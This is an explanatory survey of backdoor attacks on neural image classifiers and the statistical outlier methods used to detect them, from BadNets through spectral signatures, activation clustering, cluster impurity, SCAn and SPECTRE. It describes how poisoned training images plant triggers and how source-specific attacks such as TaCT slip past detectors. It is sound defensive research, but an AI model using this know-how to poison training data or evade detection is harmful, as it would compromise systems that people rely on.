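# Detecting Backdoored Image Classifiers from Outliers in Their Features and Identifying the Attacked Classes

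## Backdoored image classifiers and the statistics used to find them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so whoever supplies the examples can influence how the network behaves. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses this influence to plant a hidden rule that assigns any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chooses. The network works normally on all other images. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2017. Since 2018, one line of defence has been to look for statistical outliers, meaning images, classes or pairs of classes whose statistics differ from the rest by more than chance would explain.

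### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the method that most later work follows. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the network to output, and trained on the originals and copies together. In their simplest experiment, the network classified handwritten digits and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the ordinary images. They tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images were not classified as the attacker intended.

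A network can learn both to classify clean images correctly and to respond to the trigger because the two tasks hardly conflict. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its total error over the training set, and Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write that total as two sums, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. Since the trigger never occurs in the clean images, a network with spare capacity can reduce both sums at once. Testing the finished classifier only on clean images therefore doesn't measure its response to the trigger. By contrast, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that monitoring ordinary performance metrics usually exposes cruder poisoning, which aims to make a model useless.

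An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding relatively few images to the training set. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They took 1,000 automobile pictures, slightly altered four pixels in each, labelled them "truck" and added them to the training set. Over 25 repetitions, the backdoored classifiers labelled an average of 97.8% of test automobiles with this trigger as trucks. Their accuracy on clean images averaged 91.3%, against 91.5% for classifiers trained on clean data, a difference that would be hard to notice without a clean classifier for comparison.

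Those 1,000 images are about 2% of the whole training set, a share that Guo and colleagues call the poisoning ratio, but they are one in six of the images labelled "truck". A defender who searches class by class therefore faces a much higher share of poisoned images in that class than the overall ratio suggests. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gave each attack the smallest ratio at which it still succeeded often. On CIFAR-10, a small patch needed only 0.1%, or about 50 images, while a trigger that faintly warps the picture needed 5%.

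Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, so its form matters to the defender as well. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, list three common forms. An additive trigger adds a small fixed change to the pixel values, a patch replaces the pixels in one area, and a blended trigger mixes a pattern into the image at low strength. Warps fit none of these forms, and neither do triggers that a generator computes separately for each image. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, count these per-image triggers among the harder cases for defences that expect one reusable pattern.

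Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. An attacker who supplies that network controls everything, including the training procedure and the weights. Most attacks used to test detectors require only the ability to slip images into the training data. NIST considers that realistic too, because an adversary with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

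### Which classes the attack connects

In the truck example, the attacker wants images from the source class, "automobile", to be classified as the target class, "truck". An attack can have more than one source or target class. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) describe the general case as a set of (source, target) pairs that share one trigger. No class is paired with itself, and no source class appears twice, since the same trigger cannot send the same images to two classes. With K classes there are K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so a ten-class problem has 90. The usual attack patterns use very different shares of these pairs.

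| Pattern, with ten classes | Source classes | Target classes | Attacked pairs out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several-to-one | 2 to 8 | 1 | 2 to 8 |
| All-to-one | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All-to-all (each digit to the next) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Many-to-many, the general case | any | any | up to 10 |

In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so a detector that looks for one class that stands out from the others may find nothing. Gu and colleagues built such an attack in 2017, and it mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits while clean error stayed about the same. Most detectors nonetheless assume a single target. An attacker can also use several triggers. *UMD* considers only one trigger, whereas *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack with several target classes, each of which can be activated by any one of several triggers.

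An attacker has reason to prefer few source classes, because more of them usually means more doctored images in the training set and more chances that someone spots one. But a network trained to learn "automobile plus trigger means truck" often learns something closer to "trigger means truck". Xiang, Miller and Kesidis called this collateral damage. When they put the trigger on test images from the eight classes not involved in their one-to-one attacks, many of the classifiers assigned a large share of those images to the target class. Collateral damage makes the source class much harder to establish than the target, because a one-to-one attack with a lot of it looks, from the outside, much like an attack with many source classes.

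Attackers can suppress the spillover by adding a second batch of poisoned images, as Yang and colleagues do. These images carry the trigger but come from the classes that should be unaffected, and they keep their correct labels. From them the network learns that the trigger changes the predicted class only for the chosen sources. This combines dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, which the literature otherwise treats separately. In dirty-label poisoning, used in the attacks described so far, doctored images have the wrong label, so a person looking through the "truck" folder would find cars in it. Clean-label poisoning keeps every label correct, which suits an attacker who can submit images but has no control over who labels them.

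A clean-label attack needs an extra step, because a network can learn to classify genuine trucks correctly without relying on a trigger added to them. The recipe in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) takes images from the target class, alters them imperceptibly until a stand-in classifier gets them wrong, then adds the trigger and leaves the label unchanged. The alterations weaken the normal evidence for the class, so the trigger becomes the easiest feature to learn.

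### Features, logits and margins

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. An image's feature vector, or its features, is the list of activations it produces in a late layer, usually the one just before the class scores. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, this list has 512 entries.

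The last layer turns the feature vector z into one score per class, the logit:

g_k = w_k · z + b_k

Here w_k is the weight vector for class k and b_k is a constant. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the network predicts that class. If three classes have logits 7, 4 and 1, the first has a margin of 3 and the second a margin of −3.

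Features are a natural place to look for a backdoor, because a triggered automobile and a genuine truck get their high truck logits from different evidence, and that difference may remain in the feature vector. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in a traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. The idea that poisoned and clean images with the same label form distinguishable groups in feature space is called latent separability, and both attackers and theorists have since contested it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis already doubted a stricter version, in which some neurons serve the backdoor and the others serve normal classification, because nothing in ordinary training pushes a network towards such a division. Their objection does not rule out latent separability, since two groups of images can be far apart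 along a direction that combines hundreds of neurons even if no single neuron distinguishes them.

### What the defender has to work with

A defender with the training set has the best evidence, because the set contains the doctored images. The defender can train a network on the whole set, compute a feature vector for every image, and look for images whose features are unusual for their label. The aim is to remove those images and train again. In this setting, the candidate outliers are individual images.

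Detecting a backdoor is harder after training, when the defender has the finished classifier and its weights but none of the training data. This is the situation of someone using a phone app, an agency that buys a trained system without rights to the data, or a firm that no longer has the records for an old classifier. Most methods let the defender gather a few clean labelled images. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used 100 per class on CIFAR-10 and Yang and colleagues used as few as 10, while the method in *MM-BD* needs none. The defender normally has no clean classifier for the same task either. Wang and colleagues point out in *MM-BD* that if one were available, it would make sense to use it instead. The defender also has no images containing the trigger, so the only trace of the attack is whatever it left in the weights. Detectors for this setting compute a number for each class or pair of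 classes and look for an outlier.

The last chance to detect a backdoor is while the classifier is in use. The defender then has both the classifier and each incoming image, and some of those images may contain the trigger. Catching one can expose the person using the backdoor, which neither of the earlier checks can do. But the defender has to judge images as they arrive, and the compromised classifier is already in service.

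Detecting a backdoor can mean determining whether a model has been attacked, identifying the target class, or identifying the source classes. Knowing that a classifier has been attacked is enough to reject it when a replacement is available. Repair usually involves retraining the network on triggered images with their correct labels, so the defender should know which classes to treat. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an influential detector for already trained classifiers, is designed to determine whether a model has been attacked and identify the target class, but not the sources. The detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, which later papers call PT-RED, identifies a source and a target together. *UMD* is designed to identify every attacked source-target pair.

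Because of these choices, the same published accuracy may reflect an easier task in one paper than in another. Yang and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the inferred target class is right, and the PT-RED experiments by default also require a correct source.

### Deciding that a score is an outlier

An outlier score measures how far something lies from the bulk of comparable things. To judge a score, the defender needs the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores that would occur if the model had no backdoor. The p-value of a score is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as extreme. A small p-value means that a model without a backdoor would rarely produce a score that extreme.

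The trouble is where to get the null distribution. With no clean classifiers to measure, the defender must estimate it from the suspect model's own scores, and the attack may have altered some of them. Ordinary averages cope badly with this. Suppose a detector assigns ten classes the following scores, where an unusually small one is suspicious:

12, 52, 58, 61, 63, 66, 68, 70, 74, 80

The 12 looks wrong, but it is only about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean of 60.4, because it raises the standard deviation to 18.8. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

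The median, or middle value, resists this, and so does the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. Here the median is 64.5 and the distances are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 9.5, 12.5, 15.5 and 52.5, so the MAD is 6. For normally distributed data the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD, which gives a robust estimate of 8.9 and puts the 12 at 5.9 robust standard deviations from the median. Replacing the 12 with 1, or with −1,000, would not change the median or the MAD.

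A robust estimate stays accurate when some of the data are contaminated. The median and the MAD are robust as long as less than half the data are contaminated. Neural Cleanse uses them to judge its ten or more class scores, so it assumes that most labels are not targets. In an all-to-all attack every label is a target, so the assumption fails and the median describes the attacked classes.

A second difficulty is that a fixed cut-off produces false alarms more often as the number of classes grows, because the defender reacts to the most extreme score. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm when a class lies more than 2 of these robust units out. A single normally distributed score has about a 2.3% chance of being that far out on the suspicious side. For the most extreme of ten independent scores, the chance is about 21%, even if the defender knows the median and the spread perfectly. With the 43 classes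 of a common German traffic-sign dataset, it is about 63%.

The remedy is to compute the p-value of the maximum itself. Let large scores be the suspicious ones, let there be n of them, and let G(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x when there is no backdoor. The largest score is at most x only if every one of them is. If the scores are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(largest ≤ x) = G(x) × G(x) × … × G(x) = G(x)^n

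The chance that the largest is x or more is what remains (for continuous scores the difference between "more than x" and "at least x" vanishes):

p = 1 − G(x)^n

Suppose a detector scores all 90 ordered pairs of classes in a ten-class problem, and the largest score x has a tail probability of one in a thousand under the null distribution G, so that G(x) = 0.999. The order-statistic p-value is then 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, so roughly one clean classifier in twelve would produce a maximum at least this large. To bring p down to the customary 0.05, the largest score would need a tail probability of about one in 1,750.

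Scores for different pairs are not independent, since pairs that share a target class depend on the same part of the network. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the formula overstates p, which reduces sensitivity somewhat but adds no false alarms. Under any form of dependence, the true p is at most n × (1 − G(x)), which is 0.09 in the example.

The function G is a weaker point. If it is correct, p-values from clean models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.05 gives false alarms on 5% of them. But 90 scores are far too few to estimate a tail probability of one in 1,750 directly. The defender has to assume a shape for the distribution and extrapolate, as PT-RED does by fitting a curve to the pair scores least likely to be affected by an attack. The verdict then depends on the assumed shape as well as on the data.

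## 2018: looking for outliers among the training images

Two methods from 2018 search the training set for poisoned images. Both first train a throwaway network on the whole set, deliberately letting it learn the backdoor, and then search the features of each label's images for a group that differs from the rest. The method in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham et al., 2025) still starts by training on the suspect data.

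Finding the poisoned images requires the backdoored network's features because raw pixels reveal too little. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sorted poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with 58.6% accuracy using pixels alone and 99.97% using features from the trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also failed to find the poisoned images from pixels. They explain that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training pushes the network to amplify it. Genuine birds differ in shape, colour and background, but the poisoned images labelled "bird" all carry the same mark, which can dominate their features in the late layers.

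### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues treats each label separately. It computes the feature vector z_i of every image with that label, subtracts the average vector z̄, and stacks the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix. It then finds the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the direction in feature space along which these images vary most. Each image receives an outlier score:

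τ_i = ((z_i − z̄) · v)²

An image's score is its squared distance from the average, measured only along v. If the defender believes that at most N images are poisoned, the method deletes the 1.5 × N highest-scoring images from each label, then trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a network has only two features and ten images carry the label "truck". Eight are trucks, two at each of the points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The other two are automobiles with the trigger, both at (0, 10). The average of all ten is (0, 2). The variance around it is 7.2 along the first feature and 16.8 along the second, and the features are uncorrelated, so v points along the second. The automobiles each score (10 − 2)² = 64, while each truck scores 1 or 9. With N = 2, the method deletes three images, both automobiles and one truck.

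On their own, the trucks vary far more along the first feature than along the second (variances of 9 and 1). Two automobiles were enough to reverse the order, because they pull the average towards themselves and leave both groups off-centre. Let ε be the poisoned share of the label and Δ the vector from the clean average to the poisoned average. The overall average lies a fraction ε of the way along Δ, so the clean group is off-centre by ε|Δ| and the poisoned group by (1 − ε)|Δ|. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives

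(1 − ε) × ε²|Δ|² + ε × (1 − ε)²|Δ|² = ε(1 − ε)|Δ|²

and this is the extra variance in the direction of Δ. The full covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

In the example, the variance along the second feature is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.16 × 100 = 16.8. A shift in the mean therefore adds variance in one direction, and v is the direction of greatest variance.

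The paper's central lemma states how large the shift must be. Suppose that ε is below one half and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off distance from the overall average, measured along v, separates the groups well: less than a share ε of the clean images lie beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned images lie within it. When one image in ten is poisoned, the gap between the averages must be about 7.7σ. When one in a hundred is poisoned, it must be about 24.5σ, so a small attack is harder to find this way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the truck example σ² is 9 and the lemma requires a gap of 16.4, yet a gap of 10 was enough.

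A smaller gap can make the method fail completely. If the two automobiles lie at (0, 5), the variance along the second feature is only 4.8, and v points along the first feature instead. Every truck then scores 9 and both automobiles score 0, so the method deletes three trucks and keeps both poisoned images. Variation among the clean images has hidden the shift. To avoid this, detectors from 2019 to 2021 robustly estimate the spread of the clean images and rescale the features by it.

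Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight pairs of source and target classes. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L shape, and they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. Adding poisoned cars to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value of its features from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The lemma relies on one direction gaining most of the extra variance, as happened here.

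The deletion step missed at most 7 poisoned images in the attacks that used 500, and at most 14 in those that used 250, apart from two attacks where it missed 24 and 57. In those two, the backdoor had worked only 83.3% and 74.2% of the time before the deletion, so the network had probably learned the trigger less well and amplified it less. Retraining removed the backdoor even in those two attacks. Across all the attacks, the retrained networks sent triggered images to the target class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data. To test a more varied class, the researchers merged cats and dogs into "pets", and the method missed at most 6 poisoned images.

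The method does not determine whether there has been an attack, or on which class, so it deletes images from every label. With N = 500 on CIFAR-10, it discards 750 images per label, or 7,500 in all, of which at least 7,000 are clean. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93.1%, but Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that accuracy might fall more with smaller training sets. They also object that a defender would rarely know N. Choosing N by checking accuracy on test images is unsafe, since the attacker may have poisoned the test set too.

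### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues decides separately for each class whether it has been poisoned. It records the last hidden layer's activations for each image and compresses them to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which expresses data as a combination of statistically independent components. Compression helps because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. The method then splits each class in two with two-means clustering, a standard algorithm that places two centres among the points, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

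Two-means always produces two clusters, even when a class contains no poisoned images, so the defender needs a further test. The most reliable one in the paper is exclusionary reclassification, in which the defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the images left out. If those images are triggered automobiles labelled "truck", the new network has not learned to associate the trigger with "truck", so it mostly classifies them as automobiles. If they are genuine trucks, the new network can still learn what trucks look like from the other cluster, and it mostly classifies them as trucks. The test divides the number of left-out images that keep their label by the number that go to the most common other class. A ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned and that other class as the source.

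On handwritten digits, the poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.01 and the clean ones at least 6.49. Between 90% and 98% of the images in each poisoned cluster were classified as their true source class. The result was weaker for stop signs that carried a sticker and the label "speed limit". Only 45% of the removed images were classified as stop signs, but the ratio of 0.13 was still far below 1.

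This way of finding the source class avoids the problem of collateral damage, because the defender has the images the attacker doctored and the new network classifies them by their content. A person can also check the answer by eye. When Chen and colleagues averaged the images in the poisoned cluster of the "0" class, the result looked like a 9.

Knowing the source also reduces the computation needed for repair. The researchers gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training the original network on those images alone. The network converged after 14 passes through them, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. Error rates fell from 31–36% to at most 1.6%.

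The drawback is the amount of retraining. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, note that testing both clusters of every class requires training two new networks per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for a problem with 100 classes. The test also needs fairly pure clusters, because if many poisoned images remain in the training data, the new network learns the backdoor again and still classifies the removed images as trucks.

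Chen and colleagues offer two tests that take less computation. One compares cluster sizes. With 15% of a class poisoned, two-means usually split it 15 to 85, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. But one clean digit class split 30 to 70, almost the same as a class of warning signs with 30% of its images poisoned, which split 29 to 71. The defender therefore has to assume that the poisoned share is well below a third.

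The other test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point lies to its own cluster than to the other one. The score is near 1 for two compact, distant clusters and falls towards 0 when they overlap. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, although two scored 0.09 and 0.10. The researchers suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If the score exceeds the threshold, the smaller cluster counts as poisoned, so this test also relies on poisoned images being a minority.

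The digit experiments used an all-to-all attack, which activation clustering can handle because it examines each class separately and does not need any class to be clean. With 10% of the images in each class poisoned, the clustering step correctly separated 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean, and the results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. On a five-class set of American traffic signs, it was 100% accurate at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. The researchers could not install the backdoor in that network at rates of 10% or less, so these experiments did not cover very low poisoning rates.

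Chen and colleagues also tested whether two-means might split a varied class along its natural divisions and miss the poison. They merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and the method was still 99.9% accurate. Their explanation is that a backdoored network must still distinguish genuine source images from genuine target images, and poisoned images resemble the source, whereas nothing similar requires it to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label. They saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method without controlling how the defender trains the network, though attacks from 2020 onwards were designed to do so.

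### Cluster impurity

Some methods delete a preset number of images or divide every class into exactly two groups. Cluster impurity, proposed by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, instead estimates the number of groups in each class from the data. For each label, it fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the feature vectors as coming from K bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has its own centre, weight and covariance matrix, and the covariance matrix allows it to be stretched or tilted in any direction. The method uses the feature vectors without compressing them.

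To choose K, the method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose usual form is

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

where n is the number of images, m is the number of parameters in the model and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The best model has the lowest value. An extra cloud lets the model fit the data more closely, which raises L, but it also adds parameters, so BIC accepts it only if the improvement outweighs the penalty.

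Next, the method assigns each image to its most probable cluster, blurs it slightly by averaging pixels in two-by-two blocks, and classifies it again. Blurring rarely changes the predicted class of a genuine bird, but it can remove a one-pixel trigger, after which an airplane labelled "bird" tends to be classified as an airplane. The method removes every cluster in which many images change class, and their new classes indicate the source class.

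Neither step requires knowing how many images are poisoned. BIC sets the number of clusters from the data, the fit determines their sizes, and the blur test depends on how a cluster's images respond, whatever its size. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) notes that the method can therefore work even when the poisoned images in a class outnumber the clean ones. Clean classes can also split into several clusters without causing a false alarm. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, BIC selected 18 clusters across the ten classes, and only one, in the attacked class, had a high share of changed predictions.

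The method assumes that blurring destroys the trigger. According to Guo and colleagues, this limits the method to triggers with fine detail, and it also fails on clean-label poisoning. A clean-label image already has the right label, so it stays in its class after the blur. Exclusionary reclassification should have the same weakness, because a removed cluster of correctly labelled images would tend to keep its label.

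In 2019 experiments, the researchers changed a single pixel in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and labelled them "bird". In a second version, they added 1,000 automobiles and 1,000 horses, altered and labelled in the same way. They shifted the pixel's existing value by a set amount on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the trigger less conspicuous than the fixed colour Tran and colleagues had used. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method found.

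| Source classes | Shift in the pixel | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 44.3% | 62.2% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 47.4% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 61.6% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 41.7% | 57.0% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 49.6% | 67.3% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 39.1% | 63.6% | 98.4% |

Cluster impurity wrongly removed at most 0.5% of the clean images. For spectral signatures, the researchers set the threshold so that it discarded half of all clean images, but deleting half of the images at random would also have removed about half of the poisoned ones. Activation clustering with one source class wrongly removed 3.4% to 5.7% of the clean images, all from the "bird" class. A rate of 3.6% of the whole training set means losing 1,800 of the 5,000 genuine bird images.

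The comparison favored activation clustering, because the researchers specified which class was attacked and which of its clusters to delete. Spectral signatures was at a disadvantage because they applied one threshold to all classes, while the original algorithm deletes a fixed number of images from each. They also took features from the layer before the class scores, whereas Tran and colleagues had reported results for an earlier layer because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. The choice of trigger probably mattered most. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis report that all three methods did well against the more visible triggers of the 2018 paper.

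### The effect of the network's width

Xiang and colleagues, who developed cluster impurity, soon found a serious weakness in it. In 2020 they prepared 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 by combining six faint triggers with one, three or nine source classes, and added 500 to 600 poisoned images for each attack. They trained a wide and a compact version of the same type of network, with 512 and 64 filters respectively in the last group of layers. Cluster impurity detected none of the 18 attacks with the wide network, because BIC selected a single cluster for every class, including the poisoned one.

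The penalty in BIC explains why. A Gaussian cloud in 64 dimensions has 2,145 parameters: 64 for the centre, 2,080 for the covariance matrix and one for the weight. In 512 dimensions it has 131,841, while the class contains about 5,500 images. A second cloud improves the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by an average of about 1.7 per image in the compact network and about 103 in the wide one. With the compact network, cluster impurity found at least 89% of the poisoned images in every attack with three or nine source classes, but it missed one of the single-source attacks entirely.

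The other two methods cleaned the training set better with the wide network than with the compact one, even though Xiang and colleagues gave them the target class for both. When the trigger was a barely visible chessboard pattern over the whole image and the attack had a single source class, spectral signatures found 98.2% of the poisoned images with the wide network and 29.6% with the compact one. After deletion and retraining, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with the wide network and 94.8% with the compact one. In plots of the features along their two main directions, the poisoned images formed a clearly separate group in the wide network but were mixed with the clean ones in most of the compact networks. When they were mixed, two-means tended to split the class by its natural variation, as Chen and colleagues had worried it might, and discarded up to 45% of the clean images.

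Even where the groups were distinct, it was hard to tell whether an attack had occurred. With clean training data, the highest silhouette score of any class was 0.23 to 0.52, depending on the type of network, so the threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 that suited digits and traffic signs would have flagged every clean network. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.52 for the wide network to avoid false alarms, and activation clustering then missed more than half of the attacks. A defender without a clean training set for comparison could not have set that threshold.

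## 2019–2021: robust models of what clean features look like

The methods of 2018 judged whether an image was unusual for its label by comparing it with the average and spread of all images with that label. These included the poisoned images, which distorted both measures. From 2019, researchers tried to describe the clean images separately, using either a small trusted sample or estimators that tolerate contamination. By then they also knew that an attacker could make poisoned images look more like clean ones by restricting the backdoor to certain source classes.

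### Backdoors that depend on the source class

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first measured how much an ordinary backdoor depends on the trigger alone. They used the German traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes and about 39,000 training images, and put a trigger on 200 images from a single class, giving those images the target label. The trained network assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, 54.6% of triggered images from the dataset as a whole, and 98.7% of triggered images that belonged to none of the classes. It responded to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the image, which helps explain why poisoned images formed a group of their own in feature space.

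Their own attack, TaCT (targeted contamination attack), suppresses this collateral damage by adding "cover images", which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. Yang and colleagues later did the same. Attack images made up 2% of the training set. Adding only 0.1% of cover images, about 40 in total, cut the share of triggered images from other classes that went to the target to 12.1%, while the attack still succeeded on 97.0% of source images. With 1% of cover images, the figures were 4.7% and 98.0%. In a plot of the features along their two main directions, the poisoned images mingled with the genuine images of the target class.

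To measure how this affected existing detectors, they trained 1,376 traffic-sign networks with TaCT, using each class as the target with 32 different triggers, and another 1,376 with an ordinary backdoor that works on any source class. They also trained 320 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of clean classes each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the attacked classes.

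| Detector | Traffic signs, any source | Traffic signs, one source (TaCT) | CIFAR-10, any source | CIFAR-10, one source (TaCT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse did no better than chance, since a detector that flagged classes at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 95% here. It searches for a small pattern that sends images of every class to one label, and a source-specific trigger doesn't do that. Activation clustering failed because two-means could no longer find the boundary between the groups. Tang and colleagues report that spectral signatures failed too, but give no figures.

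### SCAn

The detector in the last row, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), is the researchers' own. It uses the other classes to learn how much images of one class normally differ from each other. In face recognition, each person has a face of their own, but everyone's pictures vary in similar ways, through lighting, pose and expression. SCAn therefore writes the feature vector z of an image in class c as the sum of two independent parts:

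z = μ_c + e

Here μ_c is the identity vector, which is the same for all images in the class, and e is the variation of the particular image. Both come from normal distributions with mean zero. The covariance of e, written S below, is the same in every class. The rest of the method depends on this assumption.

The defender cannot observe the two parts separately, so they estimate them from clean images with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the two covariance matrices and computes the most likely identity vector of each class and the most likely variation of each image. It then recalculates the covariances from those values and repeats both steps until the results settle.

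Next, SCAn compares two explanations of each class in the training set. Under the null hypothesis the class has one centre, and under the alternative it has two, with the same covariance S around each. To fit the alternative, the method divides the images into two groups at random, estimates the two centres, moves each image to the group with the nearer centre, and repeats. This closely resembles the two-means step of activation clustering, except that it measures distance relative to S:

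d²(a, b) = (a − b)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − b)

A gap of a given size therefore counts for more in a direction along which clean images rarely vary. The likelihood-ratio statistic adds up, over all images in the class, how much closer each image is to its group's centre than to the centre of the whole class:

J_c = Σ [d²(z, class centre) − d²(z, group centre)]

If a class has n images, a share ε of them poisoned, and the two centres lie a distance D apart in these units, the sum is n × ε(1 − ε) × D². The extra variance in spectral signatures came from the same product, but here the distance is measured relative to the spread of clean images.

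Even a clean class gives a positive J, because splitting any cloud of points in two brings the points closer, on average, to a centre. For a normally distributed class split through the middle, the gain is about 0.64 per image. To match that gain, D must be about 2.7 for a poisoned group that makes up 10% of its class, and about 5.1 for one that makes up 2.5%. SCAn therefore uses the other classes to estimate how large J is without an attack. For each class, it subtracts the median of all the J values from J and divides by 1.4826 times their MAD, the robust estimate of spread described earlier. It flags the class as attacked if the result is more than e² ≈ 7.39 from zero.

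Tang and colleagues use Wilks' theorem, a general result about the distribution of likelihood ratios, to estimate that the chance of a false alarm at this threshold is below one in a billion. The theorem does not strictly apply to a test of one group against two when the same data are used to assign images to groups, so this estimate deserves little trust, and the measured false-alarm rates are better evidence.

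Because SCAn uses the median and MAD, it only works when fewer than half of the classes are attacked. In tests with several triggers, each aimed at a different traffic sign, SCAn began to miss attacked classes at eight triggers when it had 1% of the training set as clean data. With 18%, it could handle 21 targets out of 43. An attacker can hide by targeting more than half of the classes, but doing so on the 1,001 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lowered clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

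SCAn's main experiments used 10% of each dataset as clean images. In further tests, 0.3% was enough, and detection still worked when up to 17% of the clean images in each class were contaminated. SCAn identifies the target class and separates the suspicious images within it. It does not identify the source class, although in a dirty-label attack a person could recognise it by looking at those images.

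The assumption that all classes vary alike fits faces and traffic signs better than it does arbitrary objects. Tang and colleagues found that even among faces, people with both baby and adult pictures had higher scores than other clean classes, though still well below the attacked ones. Guo and colleagues found that SCAn performed poorly on CIFAR-10 against a trigger that warps each picture. They suggest that triggers that differ from image to image change the variation within the poisoned group, so it no longer matches that of the clean classes.

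### SPECTRE

SCAn needs images the defender can mostly trust. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates what the clean images look like from the contaminated class itself. This is meant to keep natural variation among the clean images from hiding the poison, as it can with spectral signatures.

In the truck example from the previous section, spectral signatures gave the two triggered automobiles at (0, 5) a score of 0 because the eight trucks, at (±3, ±1), varied so much along the first feature. The defender could fix this by knowing the mean and variances of the trucks alone, which are (0, 0), 9 and 1. Dividing each feature by its clean standard deviation (3 and 1) moves the trucks to (±1, ±1) and leaves the automobiles at (0, 5). The average squared value is now 0.8 along the first feature and 5.8 along the second, so the direction of greatest variance is the second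 feature, where each automobile scores 25 and each truck 1.

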